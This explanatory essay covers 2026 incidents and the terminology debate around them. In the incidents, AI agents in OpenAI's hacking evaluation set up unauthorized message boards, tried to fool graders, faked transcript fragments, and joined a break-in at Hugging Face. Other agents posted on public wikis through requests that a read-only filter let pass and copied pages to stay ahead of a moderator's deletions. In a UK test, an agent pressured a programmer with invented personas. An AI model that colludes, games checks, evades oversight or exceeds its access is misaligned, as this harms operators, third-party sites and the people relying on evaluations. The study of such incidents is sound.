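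Most of the discussion was about getting ExploitGym's automated scorer to accept answers that the agents hadn't earned. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a method for producing the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI's version didn't have it, so they could have submitted their flags on the first night.

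About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though some only did supporting work, such as searching the internet for exposed passwords. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, that was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail.

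Unlike the messages, the break-ins exploited flaws. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that agents had exploited a vulnerability in Artifactory weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In July, the agents used further flaws in Artifactory and at Hugging Face to run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

The board contributed because agents used it both to share what they found and to pass on instructions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover those systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. As with Gligor's cheque-printing program, the harm came from an incoming instruction.

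Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and one persuaded another not to email the owner of a dataset. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

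### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to impossible tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

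Some of the unsolved tasks may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That would be 269 to 359 tasks, more than the 198 unsolved ones. Either the estimate is too high for the version OpenAI ran, or OpenAI's models had found the flag for some of these tasks by another route.

OpenAI also blames long reasoning. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from that of impossible tasks, because an agent with an easy task can finish before it has any reason to look around. But OpenAI itself set the limits on reasoning, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

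Neither factor explains why stuck agents would turn to one another, which OpenAI attributes to training. It trains some models to divide a job among several agents, which communicate through an approved collaboration tool, and it believes the habit carried over to agents that didn't have the tool. Typically, an agent would leave a note in a shared place as a memory aid or to test the system. Others would find the note, infer that other agents were there, and start using the place to collaborate. Training then reinforced this, presumably because collaborating sometimes helped agents earn rewards.

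The internal research model that wrote most of the July messages had also been in training while the first board existed, so it may have learned to use Artifactory in particular. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

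This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't establish it. A better test would be to train two similar models, only one with the collaboration tool, and see which is more likely to improvise a message board. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison like that.

The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues offers some indirect support. Many agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some ran experiments to help others even though this was likely to ruin their own chances. One reasoned that its experiment would be "altruistic". This is hard to explain if each agent was trying to maximize its own score, though some of those that ran the experiments believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose. A habit of teamwork seems a more natural explanation.

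### What the investigations could check

OpenAI limited the independent investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material was from 7 July or later. Wijk and colleagues saw only one agent's record from before the rebuild, so the account of the notes in May relies on OpenAI alone. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody independent has tested the explanation based on the collaboration tool. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out.

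The evidence for the July board is much better. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two, they had records from about 285 agents, which by OpenAI's later estimate covered only about 30% of the activity. They told OpenAI that they might be missing important events, and on the third visit they received more records, bringing the total to about 1,300 agents. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 and identified a likely author for six more.

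Other channels are less well covered. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized messages in Artifactory during those days. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but they didn't check it carefully. Agents also passed files to each other outside Artifactory, for instance through datasets on Hugging Face.

Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The figure of 700 attackers is more affected by this than the figure of 1,200 agents, because it depends on the model's judgement of what each agent was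 doing. The figure of 1,200 is close to the 1,196 records found by a simple text search.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases noted in the report. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their wording.

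An obvious weakness of OpenAI's report is that the company was investigating itself, although outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report contains no code and leaves out the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents.

The missing prompt makes it harder to say which rules the agents broke by writing to each other. OpenAI certainly meant to isolate them, but Wijk and colleagues don't mention a ban on contacting other agents when they summarize the instructions. They mention only that agents had to use the specified vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach. At least one agent seems to have guessed that the board was unwelcome, reasoning that using it was risky because nothing in its task told agents to help each other.

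### What it took to close the board

The board survived the attack. Many of its most active agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, but a later group rediscovered the board after 13 July and began signing messages too.

On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas in Artifactory that agents had used for messages. It then cut off the agents' access to the service and eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment. These steps went much further than the repair two weeks earlier, which had blocked a known flaw but left the agents a shared place to write. Removing Artifactory also meant losing a package service that OpenAI had good reason to provide.

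OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed the board quite openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, which makes this incident easier to catch than a new one.

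OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions that reach them through unauthorized channels. It can't train them to ignore all other agents, because it still wants them to work together through the approved tool. An agent will have to recognize which messages come from agents it is supposed to work with.

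## Agents that wrote to public wikis

While some of OpenAI's agents were leaving notes in the company's own package service, others were leaving similar notes on public websites. On 4 September 2026 Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. *Discovery* described about 18,000 posts by AI agents, many of which identified themselves as OpenAI's.

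Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before agents added roughly 17,000 posts. The agents used 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. That is four or five posts per name, compared with nearly 60 per agent on the main board in the package service. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part, because the agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several.

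### Shared answers and backup pages

These agents had much more ordinary tasks than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They were apparently answering research questions from the web, including one about cancer statistics in Iowa. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) inferred from the messages that the tasks had a time limit, so an agent could save time by using an answer that another had left. Agents also swapped tips for cheating, getting around OpenAI's restrictions, and hiding what they were doing, according to the Reuters report that broke the story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026).

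| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents posted test links on a UseModWiki practice page |
| 24 May | Agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator noticed and cleaned up the pages |
| 16 June | Activity surged, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies |
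| 22 June | Activity stopped |
| 1–2 July | Agents made a last burst of edits on a different topic |

In the busiest week, agents made more than one edit a minute, day and night, and one moderator could hardly keep up. On 19 June an agent warned that a "cleanup/deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and pointed other agents to a copy of the page under a title near the end of the alphabet. The agent knew that something was removing the pages and helped the others carry on, though it may have thought it was only protecting useful notes.

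Some posts discussed ways to attack the wiki or impersonate its moderators. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed this. The ordinary messages didn't depend on attacks or impersonation.

### How agents with read-only access could write

Browsers mainly send websites two kinds of request, one to fetch a page and the other to submit something, such as a completed form. By convention, fetching a page shouldn't change anything on the site.

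Willison concluded that OpenAI's controls relied on this convention. The agents could request pages from across the web but could submit data to only a few approved addresses. DseWiki, however, appears to run on UseModWiki, software more than twenty years old that doesn't properly distinguish between the two kinds of request. An agent could therefore save an edit using a request that OpenAI's filter treated as reading a page.

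Willison called OpenAI's assumption "quite naïve". He thought the agents knew about this weakness and searched for wikis that had it. Von Arx's team also thought OpenAI had probably allowed the agents to search the web for answers but not to post. OpenAI hadn't publicly explained how the agents posted by 9 September, when Reuters asked about further sites.

In the terms LeMay and colleagues used, this case looks more like misuse than a software flaw. Their test supports that reading, because an operator who removed the agents' access to web pages would also lose the research the agents were there to do. Any visitor to DseWiki could have made the same edits through the ordinary form. OpenAI's filter should have refused the agents' edits, but its designers had assumed that every website followed the convention, so it let them through while working as built. The wiki software's behaviour can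 still reasonably be called a design flaw, since a program that only follows links could change pages by accident.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* warned businesses not to treat nominally read-only access as a complete safeguard. A safer arrangement would give agents saved copies of web pages. They couldn't leave anything on the original site, but they also couldn't look up figures that had changed since somebody saved the copy.

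### How outsiders found the posts

Von Arx and colleagues began looking for traces of AI agents on the internet after the attack on Hugging Face, and found the wiki in late August. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of software might accept changes through requests meant for reading. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it listed UseModWiki second among them. They then used DseWiki's edit history to rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted, and published their data.

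The search started from one particular weakness, so it was most likely to find boards that relied on that weakness. It could easily have missed agents that had some other way to post.

The evidence that the posts came from OpenAI's agents was circumstantial at first. Whoever wrote the posts worked at superhuman speed on the sort of questions that AI companies use in training and testing. About half chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen such a name. Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

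Visits to the wiki from OpenAI were probably the best clue, because its staff had little other reason to visit a forgotten German programming site. Reuters described repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits by people or entities linked to OpenAI. Von Arx and colleagues took this as evidence that employees had found the board and shut the agents down.

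### What OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI largely settled the question of attribution the day after publication, when it said its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions. It compared the episode to cases it had already disclosed, but acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed this one. It also said the industry had no standard for such disclosures and promised to publish its own framework.

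OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the board. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four said that attempts to investigate the agents' activity more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

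Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argued that OpenAI knew about the agents' wiki activity before the attack on Hugging Face, partly because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses came to the wiki just before all activity there stopped. If he is right and the visits were in June, somebody at OpenAI had seen agents using one message board about two weeks before other agents started the main board in the package service. Even then, the people running the package service may not have known. Warnings failed to reach OpenAI's leaders too, which hurt the company's response in July.

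OpenAI said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. Outside researchers also think different agents were responsible, because those on the wiki had permission to use the web, while the attackers first had to escape a sandbox. Mowshowitz called the wiki the "true First Message Board", but agents posted their test links on 11 May, only a day before the first known note in the package service. By the time they began using DseWiki on 24 May, the board in the package service had been growing for more than a week.

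Both boards appeared in the same month, in different systems and with different kinds of task, which matters more than their order. The July behaviour might be due to the hacking tests, which ask an agent to break into things, but that doesn't explain the behaviour of agents looking up statistics.

It is still unclear how thousands of agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggested that the model had learned about the site during training, so new agents did not have to discover it. This would fit OpenAI's explanation for the package service, which was that training had reinforced a habit of collaborating. But Willison presented the idea only as a possibility and asked OpenAI to confirm it. The agents could also have found the wiki separately by searching for the same weakness.

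### Finds on other sites

Within days, volunteers were finding traces of agents on other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) reports counts of 18 further sites by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, and 23 by Von Arx's group. Reuters couldn't verify each site, and Von Arx warned that every estimate was incomplete.

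Most of the investigators looked for text that matched posts on the German wiki, for the same or similar names, or for work on the same obscure questions. An identical long string posted at about the same time on two little-known sites is fairly strong evidence of a connection, while a shared interest in Iowa's cancer statistics is much weaker evidence. Posts that appeared after 4 September are especially suspect, because by then anyone could read the originals and add convincing fakes to a wiki that accepts anonymous edits.

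The additional sites included a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, also described more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, which, like wikis, exist to show people text. Agents also used sites less suited to conversation, such as link-shortening services at two universities.

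At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. The requests, which contained somebody's access key and the agents' queries about crime statistics, were recorded in a publicly readable log. The log alone isn't enough to tell whether the agents wanted others to read it. If they did, they were using it to send messages. If they didn't, it exposed their work by accident, which is closer to a side channel than anything on the German wiki.

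The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced the results of its own investigation on 5 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation found edits by agents it believed were OpenAI's, but almost all were tests on pages that general readers wouldn't see. Agents had also written notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that the foundation had found no evidence of agents using its sites to coordinate. A note that no other agent reads isn't communication, although the board in the package service started with similar notes.

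### Public messages that broke a private rule

The file lock in Lampson's example, a covert storage channel in today's terms, was useful because the customer wouldn't notice it. The posts on DseWiki, by contrast, were in readable language on a public website. People build wikis to publish what visitors write, so for the rest of the world this was an overt channel.

The agents' operator, OpenAI, had a different rule. Von Arx told Reuters it was "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted its agents to coordinate or to write on the open internet. OpenAI's later use of the word "misalignment" supports this, and so does the filter, which would have had little purpose if the agents were free to post. It isn't public whether OpenAI also explicitly told the agents not to post.

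DseWiki let anyone edit, but its moderator deleted the agents' pages and its operator spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said on 9 September that OpenAI hadn't contacted him. Wikipedia's rules are more explicit. They allow bots to edit if their owners disclose them and the community's editors approve, and neither happened here.

The site's rules and OpenAI's are independent. The agents would have been sharing answers on a test even if the moderator had welcomed their posts, and somebody would have had to clean up the wiki whether or not OpenAI allowed its agents to post.

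The agents were mostly looking up public statistics, so the answers weren't secret. OpenAI's restriction protected other people's websites and the value of its own tests. An agent that copies an answer may get a good score without doing the research, and if the score is part of its training, it may learn to copy more.

Whether a channel is hidden or forbidden also affects who can find it. Von Arx and colleagues could piece together the wiki posts without OpenAI's help, whereas Wijk and colleagues needed the company's permission to study the board in its package service. Although the wiki posts were public, the moderator who saw them as early as 2 June treated them as spam, and the public learned what they were only in September, nine weeks after the last burst of edits. OpenAI could have looked for new text on the sites its agents were visiting without decoding anything, but a filter that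 checked only the type of each request would have missed the posts.

### Messages on GitHub during a British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also found an agent leaving public messages for other agents, as OpenAI's models had. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. One agent posted messages on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used these accounts and files.

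Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that an agent running Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, had exposed an access token for its GitHub account on a public page. Agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the account and began using a shared repository, a folder for a coding project, "as a message board". AISI's summary describes much the same behaviour but doesn't use that phrase.

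AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, which was far worse than the messages, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a real programmer to accept malicious code. The programmer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none. The difference may not mean much, because agents that pick up each other's accounts and instructions aren't independent. One agent's behaviour could have led to several of the nine cases.

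AISI's rules were looser than OpenAI's. The agents on DseWiki had got past a filter meant to stop them posting, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to download tools and hadn't told them not to use it for anything else. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI nonetheless considered the collaboration outside the scope of the test, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

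Nobody at AISI was watching for messages between runs. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has since said it will monitor such tests as they happen and control internet access more finely. Cutting agents off from GitHub altogether would deprive them of many of the tools they need. A filter that lets them download from GitHub but not post there should work better than such a filter did with an old wiki, provided that GitHub never saves anything in response to a read request.

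## Whether the agents' messages count as a side-channel attack

The agents that wrote to the package service, the wikis and GitHub left text for other agents to read, so nobody had to work out a secret from timing or message size. OpenAI still used the term "side channels", and whether it fits depends partly on how strictly one uses it.

### What people called the messages

OpenAI used the phrase to describe agents in training that had occasionally collaborated even though they had no tool for doing so. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, reports the same finding but calls the routes they used "improvised collaboration channels". Both documents illustrate it with an invented message in which an agent gives its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. Because the message is written, OpenAI probably meant "side" in the everyday sense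 of unofficial. The rest of the post mostly uses the term "unauthorized communication".

Wijk and colleagues used the term "unsanctioned message board" for the place where the agents wrote, and most of the press used similar names. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, published in SecurityWeek, described an "improvised message board" and a covert "swarm". SC Media called it a "secret message board", Axios a "de facto message board" and Fortune an "internal messaging board". Nolan's headline about the German wiki described the agents as using it "secretly". The messages were only partly secret, because some OpenAI staff had seen the board in the package service and anyone could read the wiki.

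Nobody seems to have publicly objected to the term "side channel", perhaps because the press preferred "message board". Writers used more technical terms for OpenAI's October test, in which agents signalled through a processor cache. Tom's Hardware wrote of "hidden channels" and a "covert cache channel", and 虎嗅网 explained how two cooperating agents differ from an attacker who infers a secret. That explanation comes closest to an objection, but it concerned agents that researchers had told to communicate.

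### The cases side by side

| Case | Carrier built for messages? | Source cooperated? | Policy crossed | Flaw exploited? | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampson's file lock | No | Yes | The customer's | No | Covert channel |
| Theft of a key through a processor cache | No | No | The key owner's | Arguably, in the processor's design | Side-channel attack |
| Two programs signalling through a processor cache | No | Yes | The operator's, if it forbids the exchange | Arguably, in the processor's design | Covert channel |
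| Eavesdropping on a chatbot's encrypted traffic | No | No | The user's | No | Side-channel attack |
| Timing a shared prompt cache | No | No | The other customer's | No | Side-channel attack |
| Data theft through link previews | Yes | Yes, on an attacker's orders | The user's and employer's | In some versions | Misused feature |
| Traces of packages that agents installed | No | No | OpenAI's | No | Side channel |
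| Agents' notes in files, from May | Partly | Yes | OpenAI's | No | Covert channel through a misused feature |
| Agents' messages in directory names, from July | No | Yes | OpenAI's | No | Covert channel through a misused feature |
| Agents' posts on wikis | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's, and often the site's | Arguably, in the wiki software | Overt channel, against the rules |
| Agents' messages on GitHub | Yes | Yes | AISI's, by going outside the test's scope | No | Overt channel, against the rules |

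In every side-channel case, the source of the information didn't cooperate. The agents that wrote messages sent them willingly, so their messages were not a side-channel attack in the strict sense. The terms for these messages in the last column are more debatable.

### Calling any unofficial route a side channel

OpenAI's phrase is arguably fine. In ordinary English, a side channel can be any unofficial route, such as a private chat during a meeting, and most readers would have understood the sentence. Official usage is also inconsistent, since MITRE lists a password check that leaks information under covert channels.

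A broad word is also useful when nobody knows yet what is happening. Someone who finds odd entries in a package service can't always tell whether agents left them by accident or were writing to each other. Both occurred in OpenAI's package service, where some agents first noticed traces of other agents' downloads, and agents later used the same cache for messages.

The broad sense covers nearly every row of the table, so it no longer distinguishes leaking information from sending it. An engineer who hears that two agents are communicating through a side channel may start by disguising response times, which does not stop an agent from leaving a note in a file. The phrase may also lead investigators to look for a stolen secret when the agent wrote the message itself.

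Calling the messages a side-channel attack doesn't matter much in conversation, but in an incident report it could waste some time for other companies that use the report to decide what to fix. OpenAI's report avoids most of the problem by describing what the agents did.

### Calling the messages a covert channel

On a stricter view, the boards were covert channels, because both ends cooperated. The May notes quite closely match the CNSSI definition of a covert channel, which NIST reproduces. They passed between agents inside OpenAI's own system, the agents used a login the company had given them, and the exchange defeated the isolation the company wanted. The definition doesn't require the two parties to have agreed on anything beforehand, so it doesn't matter that the agents were strangers. The first note is a borderline case, because cooperation requires two parties and no other agent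 had answered yet.

An obvious objection is that it seems odd to call the notes covert when they were in a plain text file that staff could open and read. An internal team did see an agent using the board in late May.

Strictly, though, a channel must be unintended or unauthorized under the CNSSI definition but need not be concealed, so a readable note can qualify. The name is a little misleading here, and a writer who uses it for a general audience should probably explain that it doesn't mean the agents were hiding.

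OpenAI found that agents tried to deceive automated graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues report that agents successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, making it look as if an agent had run a different command. The agents did this to fool the scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two reports refer to different records.

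A harder problem for the strict view is whether OpenAI had authorized the agents to leave notes. It makes more sense to judge this by what the system allowed them to do than by what OpenAI intended, and by that standard they stayed within their rights. One could object that leaving a note exceeded their authorization, because OpenAI gave them the login so that they could install packages. But if permission depended on the owner's purpose, hardly any covert channel would meet the definition, since nobody authorizes a program to open a file in order to send signals with the lock.

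The package service also existed so that one user could store a file and another could fetch it, which makes the May notes look a bit like ordinary traffic. In this respect, the July messages look more like a textbook covert storage channel, because people don't normally create folders in a package cache to communicate. The agents moved to this method after OpenAI took away the shared login, which had given them a more natural place to write.

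The strict view fits the wikis less well. The CNSSI definition concerns channels within a system, and the wikis belonged to other people. The agents also got past a filter meant to stop them from submitting data, so it is doubtful that they stayed within their access rights.

### Calling the messages forbidden use of a shared service

One could also use neither term. Agents wrote text in a shared place and other agents read it, much as employees might chat in the comments field of a company's room-booking system. Wijk and colleagues' point that the package service wasn't explicitly designed to keep users apart supports this view. So does OpenAI's statement that communication between agents isn't a problem in itself, since the company trains some of them to do it. On this view, the problem with the messages was that OpenAI hadn't allowed them.

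This best describes the wiki posts and the GitHub messages. Both sites exist to show people what others have written, and an observer who knew nothing about the agents' instructions would have seen only strange posts.

OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, and the shared package service undid some of that separation. This is an important difference from employees chatting in a company's booking system, where the company may not care because it never tried to stop them from talking.

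The description also makes the problem sound specific to one service. After OpenAI's July repair, the agents found another feature to misuse because they still had something to gain from communicating. A description that mentions only the misused feature leaves out that reason. The term "covert channel" at least draws attention to the sender and the receiver.

The messages in the package service seem to count as both feature misuse and a covert channel, since a misused feature can carry a covert channel, although these messages were unusually easy to read for one. "Unauthorized communication" covers both these messages and the wiki posts, and is probably the safest term for readers who don't know the official definitions.

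### Whether anyone was attacked

Even where the term "side channel" fits, calling the behavior an attack requires a separate argument. Agents learned from the traces of installed packages that other agents were present. OpenAI would have preferred them not to know, but the presence of other agents was hardly a secret in the way an encryption key is, and the agents whose downloads were visible lost nothing.

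A victim whose secret was taken is even harder to find in the case of the messages, because the senders wanted other agents to read them. Some messages did contain things that belonged to other people, such as the 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent posted on 10 July, but the agent had found those on the internet and was only passing them on.

An attack can also do harm without stealing a secret. Shirey's glossary defines an attack as an intentional attempt to evade a system's security services and violate its policy. Under that definition, an agent could attack OpenAI just by intentionally getting around the isolation. OpenAI would be the victim because it lost control over which agents could influence each other, and its test no longer measured what each agent could do alone.

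The agents varied widely in whether they meant to evade anything. The agent that wrote the first note wanted a missing file and doubted that anyone would reply, so calling the note an attack seems wrong. In June, agents exploited a flaw in the package service to become administrators, which was an attack by almost any definition. Many of the agents on the wikis fall between these two cases. An agent that exchanged tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions knew it was evading something, but one that only copied a statistic from the page may not have.

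"Breach" seems an adequate word for the agents' messages unless the agents knowingly defeat a control or use the messages to help harm somebody. There is some case for calling any defeat of the isolation an attack, since intent may be too hard to establish for a language model and the operator has to respond in the same way whatever the agent had in mind. But that would make "attack" broad enough to cover an employee who emails a work file to a personal address to finish it at home, which most people would call a breach of policy.

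Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the main board related to the attack on Hugging Face. The board had become part of that attack, in the way that phone calls between burglars are part of a burglary, but the agents' messages were not what broke into the servers.

Willison called the wiki episode an "accidental cyberattack". It harmed the website, where a moderator had to delete the pages, but nobody at OpenAI had planned it. It was accidental only from the company's point of view, though, because the agents made the edits deliberately.

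### The comparison with a dead drop

Security analysts already have a term for leaving information on a public website for somebody else to collect. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that attackers have used, lists it as a "dead drop resolver", after the spies' practice of leaving a package in an agreed place so that they never have to meet. An attacker posts the location of a control server on a legitimate web service, and malicious software on an infected computer reads the post and contacts that server.

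The wiki boards share some of these features. The agents used ordinary websites, where they could exchange information without connecting to each other directly. One agent's post directed others to a backup copy of a page that the moderator was about to delete, much as a resolver points to another location.

Most of the posts, however, contained the answers and advice themselves rather than pointers to them. ATT&CK's entry for two-way communication through a web service is a closer match, because it covers attackers who send commands and receive results through a legitimate site. Both entries are still about an attacker who has taken over somebody's computer and wants to control it. OpenAI was running all its agents on purpose, and no outsider controlled them.

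The comparison is useful mainly because MITRE lists these methods under command and control, not as side channels. Command and control covers the ways attackers communicate with computers they have taken over. Analysts who deal with real intrusions have therefore long classified deliberate messages on public sites separately from leaks.

### What each name suggests doing

If the problem is a leak, the operator should remove the signal. In the package service, this would have meant hiding each agent's downloads from the others, for instance by giving every agent its own cache. That might also have reduced the messages, because an agent that sees no trace of others has less reason to write to them. But it wouldn't have been enough, because the agent that left the first note in May apparently just reasoned that another agent might have the file it needed.

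Calling the problem a covert channel suggests limiting the channel's capacity or separating the two ends. Limiting capacity looks like a poor defence. If OpenAI had blocked 99% of the traffic on the main July board, about 700 messages would have remained. Some of the most harmful messages were also very short. The go-ahead that led one agent to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face needs only one bit if the receiver knows the question. Access keys are longer, but even a very slow channel can eventually leak one, as in Gligor's example of the encryption key, and many of these agents ran for days.

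Separation is more promising. OpenAI is putting high-risk code into virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, and isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines can still reach. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would go further and stop letting its frontier models use the internet during training.

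Cutting off the internet would have prevented the wiki posts but not the board in the package service, which agents could read and write to over OpenAI's own network. To close that board, OpenAI had to separate the agents from each other as well as from the outside world. Even then, agents may still share something they can use to communicate, as OpenAI found when its red-team agents communicated between isolated tasks. The remaining routes are harder to use than a text file, and an agent is less likely to find one by accident.

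If the problem is a misused feature, the remedy is to narrow permissions. An agent that installs software needs to fetch packages, but it doesn't obviously need to create anything that other agents can see. OpenAI's July repair narrowed permissions without going that far. A service that never showed one agent's changes to another would have closed both boards, but it would have to do more work because agents could no longer reuse packages that others had fetched.

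These measures don't change what the agents try to do. Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the problem is forbidden communication, the operator also has to work on the agents' training and instructions.

OpenAI is doing some of this. It is teaching its models to distrust unauthorized instructions and building training tasks that teach them to stay within their original task even when they meet "persuasive peers". It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task and stopping. The graders may matter most, because agents with impossible tasks were so heavily involved. An agent that is rewarded for reporting a missing file has much less reason to ask strangers for it.

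Some evidence suggests that instructions matter too. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But the instructions and software changed together, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from the instructions. It also measured break-ins, and an agent that won't break into a server might still leave a note. A clear instruction not to contact other agents would be easy to add, and it would establish that an agent that did so was breaking a rule.

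If OpenAI closes only the channels its staff notice, while agents still earn rewards for results they get by collaborating, training could favour channels that staff don't notice. The notes of May and July were easy to read partly because the agents had little reason to disguise them. Monitoring therefore has to keep up with training, and the operator should not reward an answer that an agent got from another agent without permission.

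Schroeder de Witt points out that an overseer can test for a hidden channel by posing as one of the participants, but that this stops working once the participants can prove who they are. Even after some agents on the July board began signing their messages, an overseer could have joined as a newcomer, since the board was open to any agent that found it. Unlike most overseers, OpenAI also runs the agents and can read their reasoning. Schroeder de Witt's argument would apply more strongly to agents that belong to different companies.

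The name also affects who responds. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its new response plan will list unauthorized coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as behaviour that can trigger escalation. This wording applies equally to a file, a folder name, a wiki page or a processor cache, so it avoids the argument about channels. Such a rule might have led the responders who recognized the message board on 27 June to report it to someone who could stop the test.
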